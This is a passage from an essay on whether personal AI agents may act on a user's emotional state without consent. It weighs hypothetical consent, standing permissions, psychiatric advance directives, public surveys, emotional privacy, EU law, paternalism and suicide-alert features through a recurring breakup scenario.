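Hypothetical consent is the most tempting kind to rely on, because the agent never has to interrupt the user. The standard objection is that it isn't consent at all. In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose Ruth would have sold her bicycle for £200 if her neighbour had made an offer. Her willingness may show that the price was fair, but he still can't leave £200 on the step and take the bicycle, because she never agreed to sell it.

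In terms of the decision rule, the objection is that the agent counts the same fact twice if it treats Ruth's probable agreement to a mute as permission. Her probable agreement means that *p*, the probability that she wants the mute, is high, and a high *p* already favors acting. Under the firm rule that Tang and colleagues proposed, no value of *p* could replace recorded permission.

In the earlier article *Hypothetical Consent*, Enoch (2017) accepts that the objection looks principled but argues that it fails in some cases. The argument depends on distinguishing two things people value in autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation is living in a way that fits one's deep commitments. Hypothetical consent does not exercise sovereignty, because only a real decision can. But it can matter for non-alienation, because what someone would have agreed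 to can show whether an action fits her commitments.

An unconscious patient who has left no instructions cannot decide on her own treatment. Her doctors can still choose the treatment she would have chosen, and it seems right that they should, even if another would be slightly better for her health. If hypothetical consent carried no moral weight, her religious or personal convictions would matter only as far as they affected her welfare.

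Hypothetical consent therefore has a small role in Ruth's case. She has put her phone down, but she is awake in the next room and will be reachable by morning at the latest. If the agent acts on a guess about what she would say, it makes a decision that she could still make herself. Relying on the guess is easiest to justify during the few hours when she can't answer, and for an action that leaves everything else for her to decide. A mute until eight might qualify, but a permanent block settles questions that she could answer tomorrow.

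Even in this small role, the hypothetical question is hard to specify. Ruth might say yes to "Quiet until eight?" and no to "Shall I stop Colin from reaching you, including about your daughter?", although both describe the same mute. Her answer might also change from yes at midnight to no at breakfast. When an agent reports that she would agree if asked, it has chosen a wording, a time and a mood on her behalf, and it can usually find a version she would agree to.

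The agent must also guess Ruth's answer, and couples in the experiment by Eyal and colleagues were confident but inaccurate when they guessed their partners' answers. A doctor who relies on a patient's hypothetical consent usually consults the family and can be held to account later, while an agent that consults only its own model of Ruth has neither check.

### What a usable standing permission would specify

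A standing permission avoids most of these problems because Ruth makes the decision herself, at a time when she can think about it. But a vague permission, such as "Look after me when I'm upset", leaves nearly everything to the agent. The table compares vague terms with terms that Ruth could check.

| Part of the rule | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "When I'm upset" | "When I write to you, after 10 p.m., that I can't take any more from someone" |
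| Action | "Deal with it" | "Mute that person. Never block, delete, or reply" |
| Duration | "Until I'm better" | "Until eight the next morning" |
| Notice | None | "Tell me at once what you did and which words of mine you acted on" |
| Cancelling | A setting somewhere in a menu | "An undo button in the notice, and stop if I say stop" |

The rule's trigger matters most. Language models are much better at telling that someone feels bad than at telling how agitated she is, so a rule that depends on how overwhelmed Ruth is would rest on a poor estimate. What she writes to the agent is a better trigger because both of them can read it. The agent may still mistake a joke for a request, but she can see the sentence in the notice and recognise the mistake.

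In the co-parent variant, she would need an exception, such as "let through anything about our daughter's health or about pick-up times". A rule should also lapse after a few months unless she renews it, because agents are known to keep following instructions after the reason for them has gone. Before she switches the rule on, the agent could show her which evenings in the past three months it would have applied to. If it would have muted her sister twice, she will want different wording. People find it hard to judge a rule in the abstract, so a trial run on her own messages would make her consent better informed at no risk to anyone.

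This kind of permission still has weaknesses. Calm people underestimate how strongly they will feel later, so Ruth on a Sunday afternoon may misjudge what she will want on a bad night. Many people will choose "ask", as Yan's participants mostly did, and will still have to decide that evening. And most users will never write a rule unless the product suggests one, so whoever drafts the suggestion has considerable influence over what they permit.

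### Instructions that bind a later self

Ruth could go further and tell the agent to ignore her later objections. This is called a Ulysses contract, after the Roman name for Odysseus. In Homer's *Odyssey*, he wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release.

Psychiatry has the most experience with consent given in advance. In a psychiatric advance directive, someone with a mental illness states, while well, which treatments they would accept or refuse in a crisis, and often names a person to speak for them. Clinicians use the directive when they judge that the patient can no longer make the decision. In a self-binding directive, the person also instructs clinicians to go ahead with treatment even if they object at the time. The Netherlands has a law for self-binding directives.

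Few people write an ordinary advance directive unless someone helps them. *Facilitated Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Swanson et al., 2006) found that 61% of patients in the United States who were offered a session with a trained helper completed a directive, compared with 3% of those who received only information. If an agent gave users a blank box for standing rules, the share who filled it in would probably be closer to 3%.

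The evidence is mixed on whether directives change what happens in a crisis. In England, Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) tested joint crisis plans, which patients and their clinicians agree on together, in a trial of 569 people with psychotic disorders. Of those with a plan, 18% were later hospitalized against their will, compared with 20% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In France, Tinland and colleagues (2022) ran a trial with 394 participants in which peer workers, who had experienced mental illness themselves, helped people write directives. Within a year, 27% of those offered this help had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the rest. The help may explain the better result, but the countries and documents also differed. Neither trial tested whether clinicians should override a patient's later refusal.

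Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK, and 82% endorsed self-binding directives, mostly because they expected an episode to distort their thinking. They had usually been through several episodes and knew how their thinking changed, whereas Ruth is going through one breakup. Being upset doesn't mean she has lost the capacity to decide, and no clinician is there to judge whether she has.

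Consent is hard to judge when a user's instructions conflict. Suppose she blocks Colin on Sunday and tells the agent, "If I ask you to unblock him late at night, refuse until morning." On Thursday at 11:40 p.m., she types, "Unblock him."

A good argument for refusing is that she foresaw this moment and asked for help with it. If the agent gives in at once, her Sunday instruction achieves nothing, and she might reasonably complain on Friday that the agent failed her. Waiting eight hours usually does little harm. People accept much stricter arrangements elsewhere. GAMSTOP, the British scheme that lets gamblers exclude themselves from licensed websites, does not let them cancel before their chosen period ends, and the shortest period is six months.

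But no one urgently needs a gambling site at midnight, whereas Ruth might urgently need to reach Colin, since their daughter may be with him and may be ill. Ruth may have learned something between Sunday and Thursday, and the agent can't tell a new reason from the old longing based on two words. It could ask for her reason, but then it would be making itself the judge of whether she may contact someone. She can also unblock Colin herself in her phone's settings, so the agent's refusal would be only an obstacle unless it also kept her out of the settings, which would be a much more serious interference than the one she agreed to.

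A delay that Ruth can end respects both instructions better than a refusal, because it reminds her of the earlier one without binding her to it. The agent could show her what she wrote on Sunday, ask whether she still wants to go ahead, and unblock Colin if she says yes. On Sunday she could also choose a ten-minute wait, with an exception for anything involving their daughter. Personal agents should generally require less to end an intervention than to begin one, because a user who ends it can see the result and change her mind again.

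The threat variant is harder because the person who wants the block lifted may be Colin, who could be standing beside Ruth when she types. If the agent refuses, he may become angry, and if it complies, he regains access to her. No general rule that Ruth could write in advance covers both dangers, which is a reason to work out such instructions with a domestic abuse specialist who knows her situation.

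### What people say they want

Several groups have asked the public about agents that act on their behalf, but most did not ask about agents acting on users' feelings. The most direct study of that question, *Data Subjects' Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions* (Roemmich and Andalibi, 2021), is also one of the smallest, with interviews of 13 adult social media users in the United States. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a platform had used software to detect the emotions in one of their posts, then asked how they would feel if it intervened to support their wellbeing.

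Most reactions were negative. Participants doubted that software could care about them or match a therapist's expertise, and several suspected the company's motives. One said, "I think their goal is to earn money." A minority saw some benefit for other people, such as those with nobody to turn to, but participants stressed that people should control whether they received such interventions. Their attitudes also depended on whether the software was accurate, accounted for context and did any good.

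The interviewers told participants to suppose that they had stated their feelings in the post clearly enough for any reader to understand. Much of their discomfort therefore had little to do with software misreading them. If Ruth feels the same way, she might object to a mute she hadn't requested, even though she had told the agent how she felt.

The interviews can't show how common this attitude is. Most participants were women, most had a college degree, and the researchers thought they might be unusually careful about privacy. Participants were thinking of a social media company whose interests they distrusted, not an agent they had chosen to work for them. The researchers deliberately left "intervene" undefined, so participants weren't responding to a specific, limited action such as a one-night mute with an undo button.

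A second study by the same researchers is larger but further from Ruth's situation. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed 300 people chosen to represent US adults and another 385 who were people of color, belonged to minority genders or had a mental illness. Participants judged 56 scenarios in which an employer or healthcare provider inferred emotions. Each scenario combined one of these two settings with one type of data (images or language) and one of 14 purposes, such as diagnosis or preventing harm.

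Every scenario assumed consent and confidentiality, yet people generally judged emotion inference unfavourably. This suggests that consent doesn't make people comfortable with it, though the study couldn't measure how much consent helps, because no scenario lacked it. Judgments also clearly depended on the purpose. At work, people were more positive about improving safety or mental health support for a whole group than about medical diagnosis. The second sample had stronger privacy concerns overall but was more favourable to purposes that could improve access to care. A company that relied on average attitudes could therefore misjudge both the worries and the hopes of the people most likely to need support.

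Participants preferred inference from speech or text to inference from faces, according to a heading in Roemmich (2025), *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI*, but they rated both low. Ruth's agent mostly reads text, so this gives it only a slight advantage over one that reads faces.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on the sixth round of Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys. About eight in ten of more than a thousand participants preferred a system that asks before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, even if asking made it slower. Participants also wanted agents to explain their reasons and make mistakes easy to undo.

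The published summary mentions no question about feelings. Family logistics comes close to the co-parent variant, where a muted message might be about pick-up times, but people may not see muting Colin's insults for a night as high-stakes. The survey also posed the choice between speed and permission in general terms, and someone who prefers to be asked about a bank transfer might still welcome an agent silencing her phone without asking when she is in tears.

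Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised two forums in which participants read balanced briefing material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts before giving their final opinions. The November 2025 forum involved 503 people in the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were cautious about medical and financial uses but more open to these uses with safeguards such as approval before a final action. They also preferred agents to ask about norms rather than assume them.

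That last result concerns cultural norms, so it doesn't settle whether an agent should ask Ruth. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture based on what the user told them, not on inferences from location or language. People who object to those inferences may well object to an agent guessing their mood from their messages, but the forum's published results don't show whether anyone asked them about that.

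An earlier forum, held in October 2024, came closer to the subject. It asked 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss how proactive and how personal agents should be. Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) summarises the results in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Participants preferred to be told when an AI was picking up emotional cues, and were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks on their own if this wasn't transparent. They also found help with real-life relationships more acceptable when the other person knew about it, which most discussions of the user's consent leave out. By that standard, Colin should know that an agent filters his messages, at least where telling him is safe.

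The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* also reports that participants in the same forum favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues. After the discussions, fewer of them agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. These results are compatible with a wish for transparency. Responding to a cue can mean speaking more gently, and neither summary reports a question about muting or blocking someone. Meta, which sells AI products, was a partner in both forums, but Stanford ran the deliberations. In 2024, Stanford also compared the participants with a control group of 1,033 people who answered the surveys without deliberating.

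Fear of manipulation also affects how people will respond to any agent that reads emotions. *On manipulation by emotional AI* reports a representative UK survey of 2,068 adults, in which large majorities worried about manipulation through social media that profiles emotions and through toys that respond to a child's feelings. These products serve other people's interests as well as the user's. Someone who worries about them might trust an agent that serves only her interests, or might doubt that any company would sell one.

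### When the inference itself is the problem

Errors are the main danger of emotion inference in the arguments so far, but two philosophers argue that accurate inference can also be dangerous, and that better models would therefore make some problems worse.

Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that AI systems can restrict people's autonomy by manipulating their emotions. Autonomy depends on deliberation, which includes checking whether a motive fits one's own values and beliefs. Emotions influence this deliberation, and AI systems can be designed to induce or regulate emotions, so they can interfere with it. Accurate emotion recognition increases the danger because it lets a system learn which emotion leads a particular person to which action, and then check whether its influence has worked.

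Farina's example is a recommendation system whose task is to keep a user on a platform. It learns that she stays longer and posts more when she is angry, so it shows her an article like those that have angered her before. She may then sign a petition without being forced to, acting on a moral judgement that the system has just induced.

This is different from ordinary influence because she can't see the reasons behind it. Farina, following the philosopher Michael Klenk, holds that manipulation involves an injustice that produces mental states the person would not otherwise have had, and that it can result from carelessness as well as intent. Ruth's calm after a secret block closely fits this description. She is calm because she believes that Colin has stopped writing. She can't see the real reason, and the agent's designers may have meant well. By the same account, a mute with a notice that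 quotes her own words is not manipulation, because she can see the reason for it.

The argument depends on emotions mattering in deliberation, and Farina offers two accounts of how they do. On the stronger account, a moral judgement is a feeling that reasoning justifies afterwards, so whoever controls the feeling controls the judgement. On the weaker account, emotions help people notice their values. The weaker account is enough for Ruth's case. If Colin's email about going to court makes her furious, she can tell from her fury how much the weekends with her daughter matter to her. An agent that softens the email to spare her feelings also removes that signal just when she has a decision to make.

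The more convincing part of Farina's argument is the requirement that Ruth can find out what is influencing her and why. Farina also argues that Ruth can be unfree even if nobody forces her, citing experiments in which situations strongly affected behaviour, including Milgram's on obedience and the Stanford prison experiment. The prison experiment is weak support because psychologists have since criticised it severely. This reasoning would also make Ruth unfree in any environment, since every environment shapes behaviour, and an agent that changed nothing would leave her to be influenced by Colin.

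Farina also accepts that some such influence is beneficial. People who can't control an emotion that leads them into danger might prefer a system that warns them or nudges them away from it. The influence becomes a problem when the user would not consent if asked, doesn't know about it, or knows that the system reads emotions but not what it does with them. The first condition uses hypothetical consent as a veto, which is more modest and easier to defend than treating it as permission. If Ruth would refuse the block, the agent has a reason not to impose it, but her likely agreement would not by itself authorise the agent to act.

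Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, argues that people are harmed when they can no longer keep their feelings to themselves. Everyone shows some emotion unintentionally, and friends notice, but people can also manage what they show, for example by staying composed at work during a divorce or hiding irritation at dinner. Prégent calls this ability expressive discretion and argues that social life depends on it, because it lets people present themselves as they choose, keep their roles apart and smooth over conflicts. On this account, a person's moral right to emotional privacy is violated if and only if something defeats her ability to manage what others can read of her feelings. Stronger considerations can override this right.

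To isolate this harm, Prégent imagines emotion recognition that never makes a mistake. In one scenario, Alfred wears smart glasses and a watch to help him manage stress. At a dinner with friends, the system detects sexual desire when a friend's spouse speaks, and his phone displays "arousal spike (87%)" where two guests can see it. Alfred has done nothing wrong and bought the devices himself, but he has lost the chance to deal with the feeling privately.

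Ruth's agent could do something similar without displaying a score. If it tells Colin she isn't reading messages tonight, he learns that he has upset her, which she may have been trying hard to hide. A worried message to her sister would reveal much more. Emotional privacy is therefore another reason to choose actions only the user can see.

An objection by the legal philosopher Jesper Ryberg applies to this whole approach. Writing about surveillance cameras, he asked why a camera should violate privacy if someone looking out of a window does not. The same question can be asked about software that reads feelings, since people read each other's feelings all the time. Prégent replies that human readings are tentative, open to correction and part of a two-way exchange, while a perfect system would read everyone constantly and in one direction only. Small improvements can add up to a different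 kind of thing, as when mobile phones became smartphones.

The reply is plausible, but it assumes part of what it needs to show. Prégent stipulates that a fully functional system has already crossed the threshold at which emotion recognition becomes a different practice, and admits that such thresholds are almost impossible to locate. Current systems seem well short of it. People can still mislead them, and one user of the companion app PAIR learned to soften her wording to get better responses. But even an inaccurate system may have some of this effect. In the study by Hollis and colleagues, people set aside their own judgement because they believed a device's was more accurate. If Ruth's sister trusted the agent over Ruth's "I'm fine", Ruth would lose some control over how her sister saw her, even if the agent was wrong.

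Prégent takes an unusually strict position on consent. Someone can consent to a limited disclosure, such as emotion analysis during an airport security check in exchange for a shorter queue. But consent alone can't justify continuous monitoring in settings such as friendship, where people depend on being able to hold something back, because losing that ability also affects others, as when Alfred's consent to his watch changed the dinner for everyone at the table.

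Applied strictly, this would limit what Ruth may agree to for her own good, and she could fairly call that paternalistic. She might want an agent that knows how she feels, and her sister might be glad she has one. Alfred's case is also less troubling than it first appears, because Prégent suggests fixing it by dropping the visible notifications and letting him look at his data in private. If that design is acceptable, the inference itself was tolerable and most of the harm came from the display.

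The position does help choose between standing permissions. A rule such as "act when you can tell I'm overwhelmed" requires the agent to monitor Ruth's feelings throughout every evening, in messages to her friends as well as to Colin. A rule that applies only when she tells the agent she has had enough requires no such monitoring. As with the airport check, she knows when it applies and can avoid it, here by saying nothing. A trigger in her own words therefore protects her privacy and is also more accurate.

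### What the law restricts

European law is stricter about emotion inference than most, but its rules on this don't cover most of what Ruth's agent does. The EU's AI Act counts inferring emotions or intentions as emotion recognition only if the inference is based on biometric data, meaning data from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The table applies this definition to evidence the agent might use.

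| Evidence | Emotion recognition under the Act? |
|---|---|
| The words in Ruth's messages | No |
| The hour and the number of Colin's messages | No |
| Her tone of voice | Yes |
| Her face on the phone's camera | Yes, if the agent infers an emotion from it |
| Her heart rate, used to infer fear | Yes |
| Her typing rhythm | Yes, on the European Commission's reading |
| Her sleep data, used to infer tiredness | No, because the Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion |

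The rule's distinction between words and biometric signals doesn't depend on which reveals more. Ruth's words reveal more about her evening than her pulse does, and models interpret them better. The rule takes this form partly because much of the criticism that led to it concerned face-reading software. An agent can therefore infer from ten years of private messages that she is miserable without operating an emotion recognition system under the rule.

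The Act's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools has applied since 2 February 2025, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission's guidelines read it in line with the definition, which is why they exclude written text. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could still read the ban more broadly. The ban would matter to Ruth if her employer supplied the agent and it analysed her voice in meetings, but it doesn't cover use of the agent in her private evenings.

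Since 2 August 2026, anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system has had to inform the people exposed to it. A private person using a system for non-professional purposes does not count as a deployer, so Ruth would not have to tell Colin if she ran software that analysed his voicemails, although a company that deployed the software might have to. Informing people is also much less than obtaining their consent.

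The Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties would have applied from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The December 2027 date applies to emotion recognition.

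A separate ban on manipulative AI is not limited to biometric data, so it could apply to text. *On manipulation by emotional AI* reports that the European Parliament voted, while the law was still a draft, to cover systems that distort people's behaviour whether or not anyone intended it. The final Act covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour, and which cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Farina's recommendation system might be covered if the harm were serious enough. An agent that misguidedly softened Colin's email to make it kinder probably would not be, unless its makers had designed it to deceive.

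The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data, including text and what a company infers from it. Where a company relies on consent, the person must give it freely, for a specific purpose, with adequate information and by a clear affirmative act. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. This rules out presumed and hypothetical consent and makes implied consent hard to establish. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, which is a reason to put an undo button in the notice rather than a setting deep in a menu.

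EU law gives extra protection to sensitive data, including data about health and sex life, but does not list emotions as a category. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can also be sensitive if they reveal a protected fact indirectly, in a case where a partner's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation. An inference that Ruth is depressed would probably count as health data, while an inference that she is annoyed with Colin probably would not. A company generally needs explicit consent, or one of a few other legal grounds, to use sensitive data. An agent that monitors moods will eventually infer something about health, so its provider would be wise to get explicit consent from the start.

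The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary or a law authorises them. Muting Colin for one night is unlikely to have a significant enough effect, but blocking him during their custody dispute might, for both of them. Courts have dealt mostly with decisions by lenders and other institutions, so it is uncertain how the right applies to a person's own agent.

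Outside the EU, fewer rules apply. *On manipulation by emotional AI* notes that the UK had no law explicitly addressing emotion recognition, although its data regulator had warned against high-risk uses. Roemmich and Andalibi observed in 2021 that US protections for medical and mental health data did not cover what companies infer from people's online behaviour. Companies could therefore sell these inferences, often without the person's knowledge.

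None of these laws lets Ruth consent for Colin. His messages contain his personal data, and an agent that studies them for signs of hostility may infer his emotions as well as hers. The GDPR exempts what people do for purely personal purposes, so Ruth may read his messages, sort them or show them to a friend. The exemption does not cover a company that processes them for her. That company, which Colin has probably never heard of, needs its own legal ground for analysing what he wrote.

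## Acting without consent to prevent serious harm

The other half of premise 4 is that Ruth's agent needs no permission. Most people accept that acting without permission is sometimes justified. A bystander may pull a stranger out of the path of a bus without asking, and a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient. Philosophers discuss such cases under the heading of paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their consent.

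### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that an adult's own good is never a sufficient reason to coerce him. But he thought an official may seize a man who is about to step onto a bridge the official knows is unsafe, if there is no time to warn him. Mill thought this takes away no real liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or in a "state of excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

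Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits interfering with a person's choice only to find out whether it is voluntary, or when it is not really voluntary, for example because the person is mistaken about the facts or unable to reason. Hard paternalism permits interfering even with an informed and voluntary choice, on the grounds that it is bad for the person who makes it. Feinberg defended the soft kind and rejected the hard kind. If a man knows that a bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, a soft paternalist has to let him go.

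An agent could meet a real bridge case. Suppose that in the threat variant, Ruth has moved house and gets a text from an unfamiliar number: "It's me, new phone. What's your address again?" She thinks the sender is her sister and starts to reply, but the agent recognises the number as one that Colin used last year. The agent would be right to hold her reply while it warns her, because she is mistaken about a fact, the harm could be severe, and the hold lasts only the few seconds she needs to read the warning. It can do this without knowing how she feels.

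The mute at 11:41 p.m. is different because Ruth already knows that the messages come from Colin and that they upset her, and she could mute him herself. To justify the mute, a soft paternalist would have to hold that her feelings have made her choice not to mute him involuntary.

A hard paternalist would have to believe that the agent knows what is good for Ruth better than she does. Hard paternalism has serious defenders, including Sarah Conly. Her *Against Autonomy* (2013) argues that people so often choose badly by their own standards that governments should sometimes stop them, for example by banning cigarettes. But her argument relies on evidence about large populations and on governments that have to defend their rules in public. An agent that blocks one man on one evening has only its guess about Ruth, and it may never have to defend the block to anyone.

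### Anger, grief and voluntary choice

Mill's exception for excitement could seem to apply to Ruth's evening. Feinberg, too, lists agitation, fatigue and powerful passion among the things that can make a choice less voluntary. He treats voluntariness as a matter of degree and requires more of it when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. Someone whose husband died this morning may be in no state to sell her house this afternoon, but she can still decide whom she wants to see.

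But ordinary anger and grief do not take away a person's ability to choose. Grieving people arrange funerals, and angry people resign from jobs they are right to leave. People are rarely calm about what matters most to them, so if being upset were enough to make a choice involuntary, others could overrule many of a person's most important decisions.

English law sets a much higher bar. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions. Someone lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it, or communicate their decision. An unwise decision alone does not show incapacity. Nothing about Ruth's evening suggests that she lacked capacity, since she knew what was upsetting her and put down the phone.

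The argument from strong emotion also undermines the agent's case. If Ruth is too upset for the agent to respect her choice to leave Colin unmuted, she is also too upset for it to treat "I can't take another message from him" as a request. On Feinberg's sliding scale, her distress is a reason to delay a permanent block, which is harder to undo than leaving Colin unmuted.

Even if some level of agitation did make a choice involuntary, the agent would have to detect it, which language models do very poorly.

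### When doctors treat without consent

Medicine has the most developed rules for acting without consent. They differ between countries, but doctors generally must meet something like the five conditions in the table.

| Condition | An unconscious crash victim | Ruth at 11:41 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| The person cannot make the decision | Yes | No. She is upset but can think and answer |
| Waiting risks death or serious harm | Yes | No, unless Colin has threatened her |
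| There is no time to reach her or someone entitled to decide for her | Usually | No. She is in the next room and will be reachable by morning |
| She has not already refused | Yes, unless she carries a card or has left instructions | Yes, as far as the agent knows |
| The doctor does only what cannot wait | Yes, if the surgeon stops the bleeding and leaves the rest | A mute until eight might pass. A permanent block would not |

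The condition about refusal applies even when the doctor is probably right about the patient's medical interests. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a Canadian court upheld an award of $20,000 against a doctor who gave blood to an unconscious woman after a car crash. She was a Jehovah's Witness and had refused blood on a card she carried. The transfusion may well have saved her life. If Ruth had once told her agent never to touch her contacts, a good guess about her welfare would not entitle it to ignore that instruction.

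A doctor also examines the patient and writes down the reasons for the treatment. An agent has only messages and sensor readings, and nobody can check its judgement afterwards unless its maker designed it to keep a record that others can inspect.

Some devices satisfy these conditions. When an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and asks whether she is all right. If she stays still for about a minute, it counts down and then calls the emergency services. The watch relies on a physical event instead of a mood, and it acts only after asking and getting no response. Ruth's silence after she puts down her phone is not comparable, because people put down their phones every night.

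### Suicide risk and a contact chosen in advance

The case for acting without consent is strongest when someone may be about to die by suicide, because death is permanent and the wish to die is often temporary. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) reviewed long-term studies of people treated for self-harm and found that typically fewer than one in ten had died by suicide after nine or more years. A soft paternalist can therefore argue for stopping someone tonight because she will probably choose differently next week.

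Even for Trusted Contact, a feature meant to prevent serious harm, OpenAI chose to ask for permission in advance. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* announced the feature in May 2026, and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, gives further details.

| Step | What happens | What people can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Opting in | An adult user names one other adult in the settings | She can change or remove the contact later |
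| Acceptance | ChatGPT sends the contact an invitation that explains the role | The contact has a week to accept, can decline, and can leave at any time |
| Flag | Software flags a conversation that may show a serious risk of suicide | Nobody has a say at this point |
| Telling the user | ChatGPT warns her that it may notify her contact and suggests ways to start a conversation | She can get in touch with the contact first |
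| Review | A small team of trained people assesses the conversation, with a target of under an hour | The reviewers can decide against a notice |
| Notice | The contact learns that suicide came up in a worrying way, but sees no details or transcript | The contact can check in with the user |

A user who opts in gives OpenAI standing permission to notify her contact, so the notice is not unilateral in the sense used for Ruth's agent. The warning before the review gives her further control. OpenAI states that if she does not receive it, the conversation does not go to reviewers and the contact is not notified. An agent that messaged Ruth's sister on its own initiative would have neither Ruth's permission nor her sister's agreement, and perhaps no human check.

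The feature still has drawbacks. The contact sees no transcript, but strangers at OpenAI may read the conversation. According to the sample notice, the system may have misread what the person feels. A user who gets the warning might stop confiding in ChatGPT, or avoid certain words next time.

A standing permission can also go out of date. Suppose Ruth named Colin as her trusted contact while they were together and forgot about it. In the threat variant, where Colin is dangerous, he would learn from a notice that she was at her most vulnerable. Ruth would see from the warning that he was still her contact, but it is unclear from OpenAI's help page whether removing him then would stop a notice already under review. Periodically reminding users who their contact is would reduce this risk.

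OpenAI describes Trusted Contact as one layer of support, not an emergency service. It consulted clinicians and the American Psychological Association, but neither its announcement nor its help page reports how many notices it has sent, how many were mistaken or what happened to the users. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, says more generally that companies publish too little about how their voluntary safeguards work and how effective they are.

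The closest evidence that such a feature could save lives comes from a programme run by people. King, Arango and colleagues (2019) followed up a trial in which teenagers in hospital because of suicide risk named trusted adults, who attended a training session and received weekly phone calls for three months. Over the next 11 to 14 years, 2 of the 223 teenagers in the programme died, compared with 13 of the 225 who received only usual care. This is encouraging, but the deaths were few and had various causes. The adults had months of professional support, while a trusted contact gets a short message and a link to advice.

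### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of an earlier feature that alerts parents when ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account. The main difference is that adults choose someone they trust to receive the alerts, whereas teenagers' alerts go to their parents.

Paternalism is easier to defend towards children than towards adults. Mill excluded children from his harm principle, and parents make many decisions for them without their consent. A parent can also take a child to a doctor the same night or remove something dangerous from the house, which a friend cannot do.

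However, a parent may be part of the problem. A girl might tell a chatbot that she wants to die because her father hits her, or because she is afraid her parents will learn that she is gay. Even if an alert doesn't include a transcript, her parents could get angry and demand to know what she wrote. Parents are usually the right people to tell, but this risk is a reason to have a trained person look for signs of danger at home before sending an alert.

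Parental tools also depend on parents to set them up and manage them. JCOTS notes that families have to manage different settings in many products, and that people it interviewed found that some features did not work well. Such alerts do not protect a teenager whose parents never link an account, and those parents may also be the least likely to notice that something is wrong.

### How well software can predict suicide

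Researchers have used questionnaires for decades, and more recently machine learning, to try to identify who will attempt suicide. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Most of the algorithms used health records to predict a suicide or a hospital visit for self-harm, often over a year or more.

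The algorithms correctly classified 91% to 95% of the people who did not go on to harm themselves, but identified only 45% to 82% of those who did. Between 6% and 17% of the people they labelled high-risk later harmed themselves or died by suicide. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the software was no better than the older questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening or deciding who gets treatment. They recommended that hospitals assess the needs of everyone they treat for self-harm, instead of reserving help for those with a high score.

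They also calculated how a fairly good test would perform in different groups. A positive result multiplies the odds of the outcome by ten. About 1 person in 10,000 in the general population dies by suicide each year, so only 0.1% of the people flagged would die by suicide within a year. Among people recently discharged from hospital after self-harm, 16% harm themselves again within a year, so 66% of those flagged would do so. Most users of a personal agent resemble the general population.

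Results for teenagers are similar. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, another meta-analysis, found that software identified about half of those who injured themselves without meaning to die and correctly ruled out 96% of the others.

Chat software has an easier task in one respect because it can assess what someone is writing now, and a person describing a plan gives much better evidence than an old hospital record. But such conversations are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *ChatGPT introduces a trusted contact feature for users at risk of self-harm* puts the number at more than one million of 800 million weekly users.

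Suppose software checks 100,000 users in a week and 150 of them are in this group. Suppose also that it detects 90% of the 150 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which are invented and generous rates. It would produce 135 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 12% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 740 of the other users.

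Such an alarm is still useful because it raises the chance that a user is in the group from 0.15% to 12%, which is ample reason to ask how she is or show her a crisis line number. For every user who needed the number, about seven others would see one they could ignore. Sending the police to all eight homes would be much harder to justify. Human review helps by removing false alarms. If reviewers dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct ones, 56% of the resulting notices would be justified.

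### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

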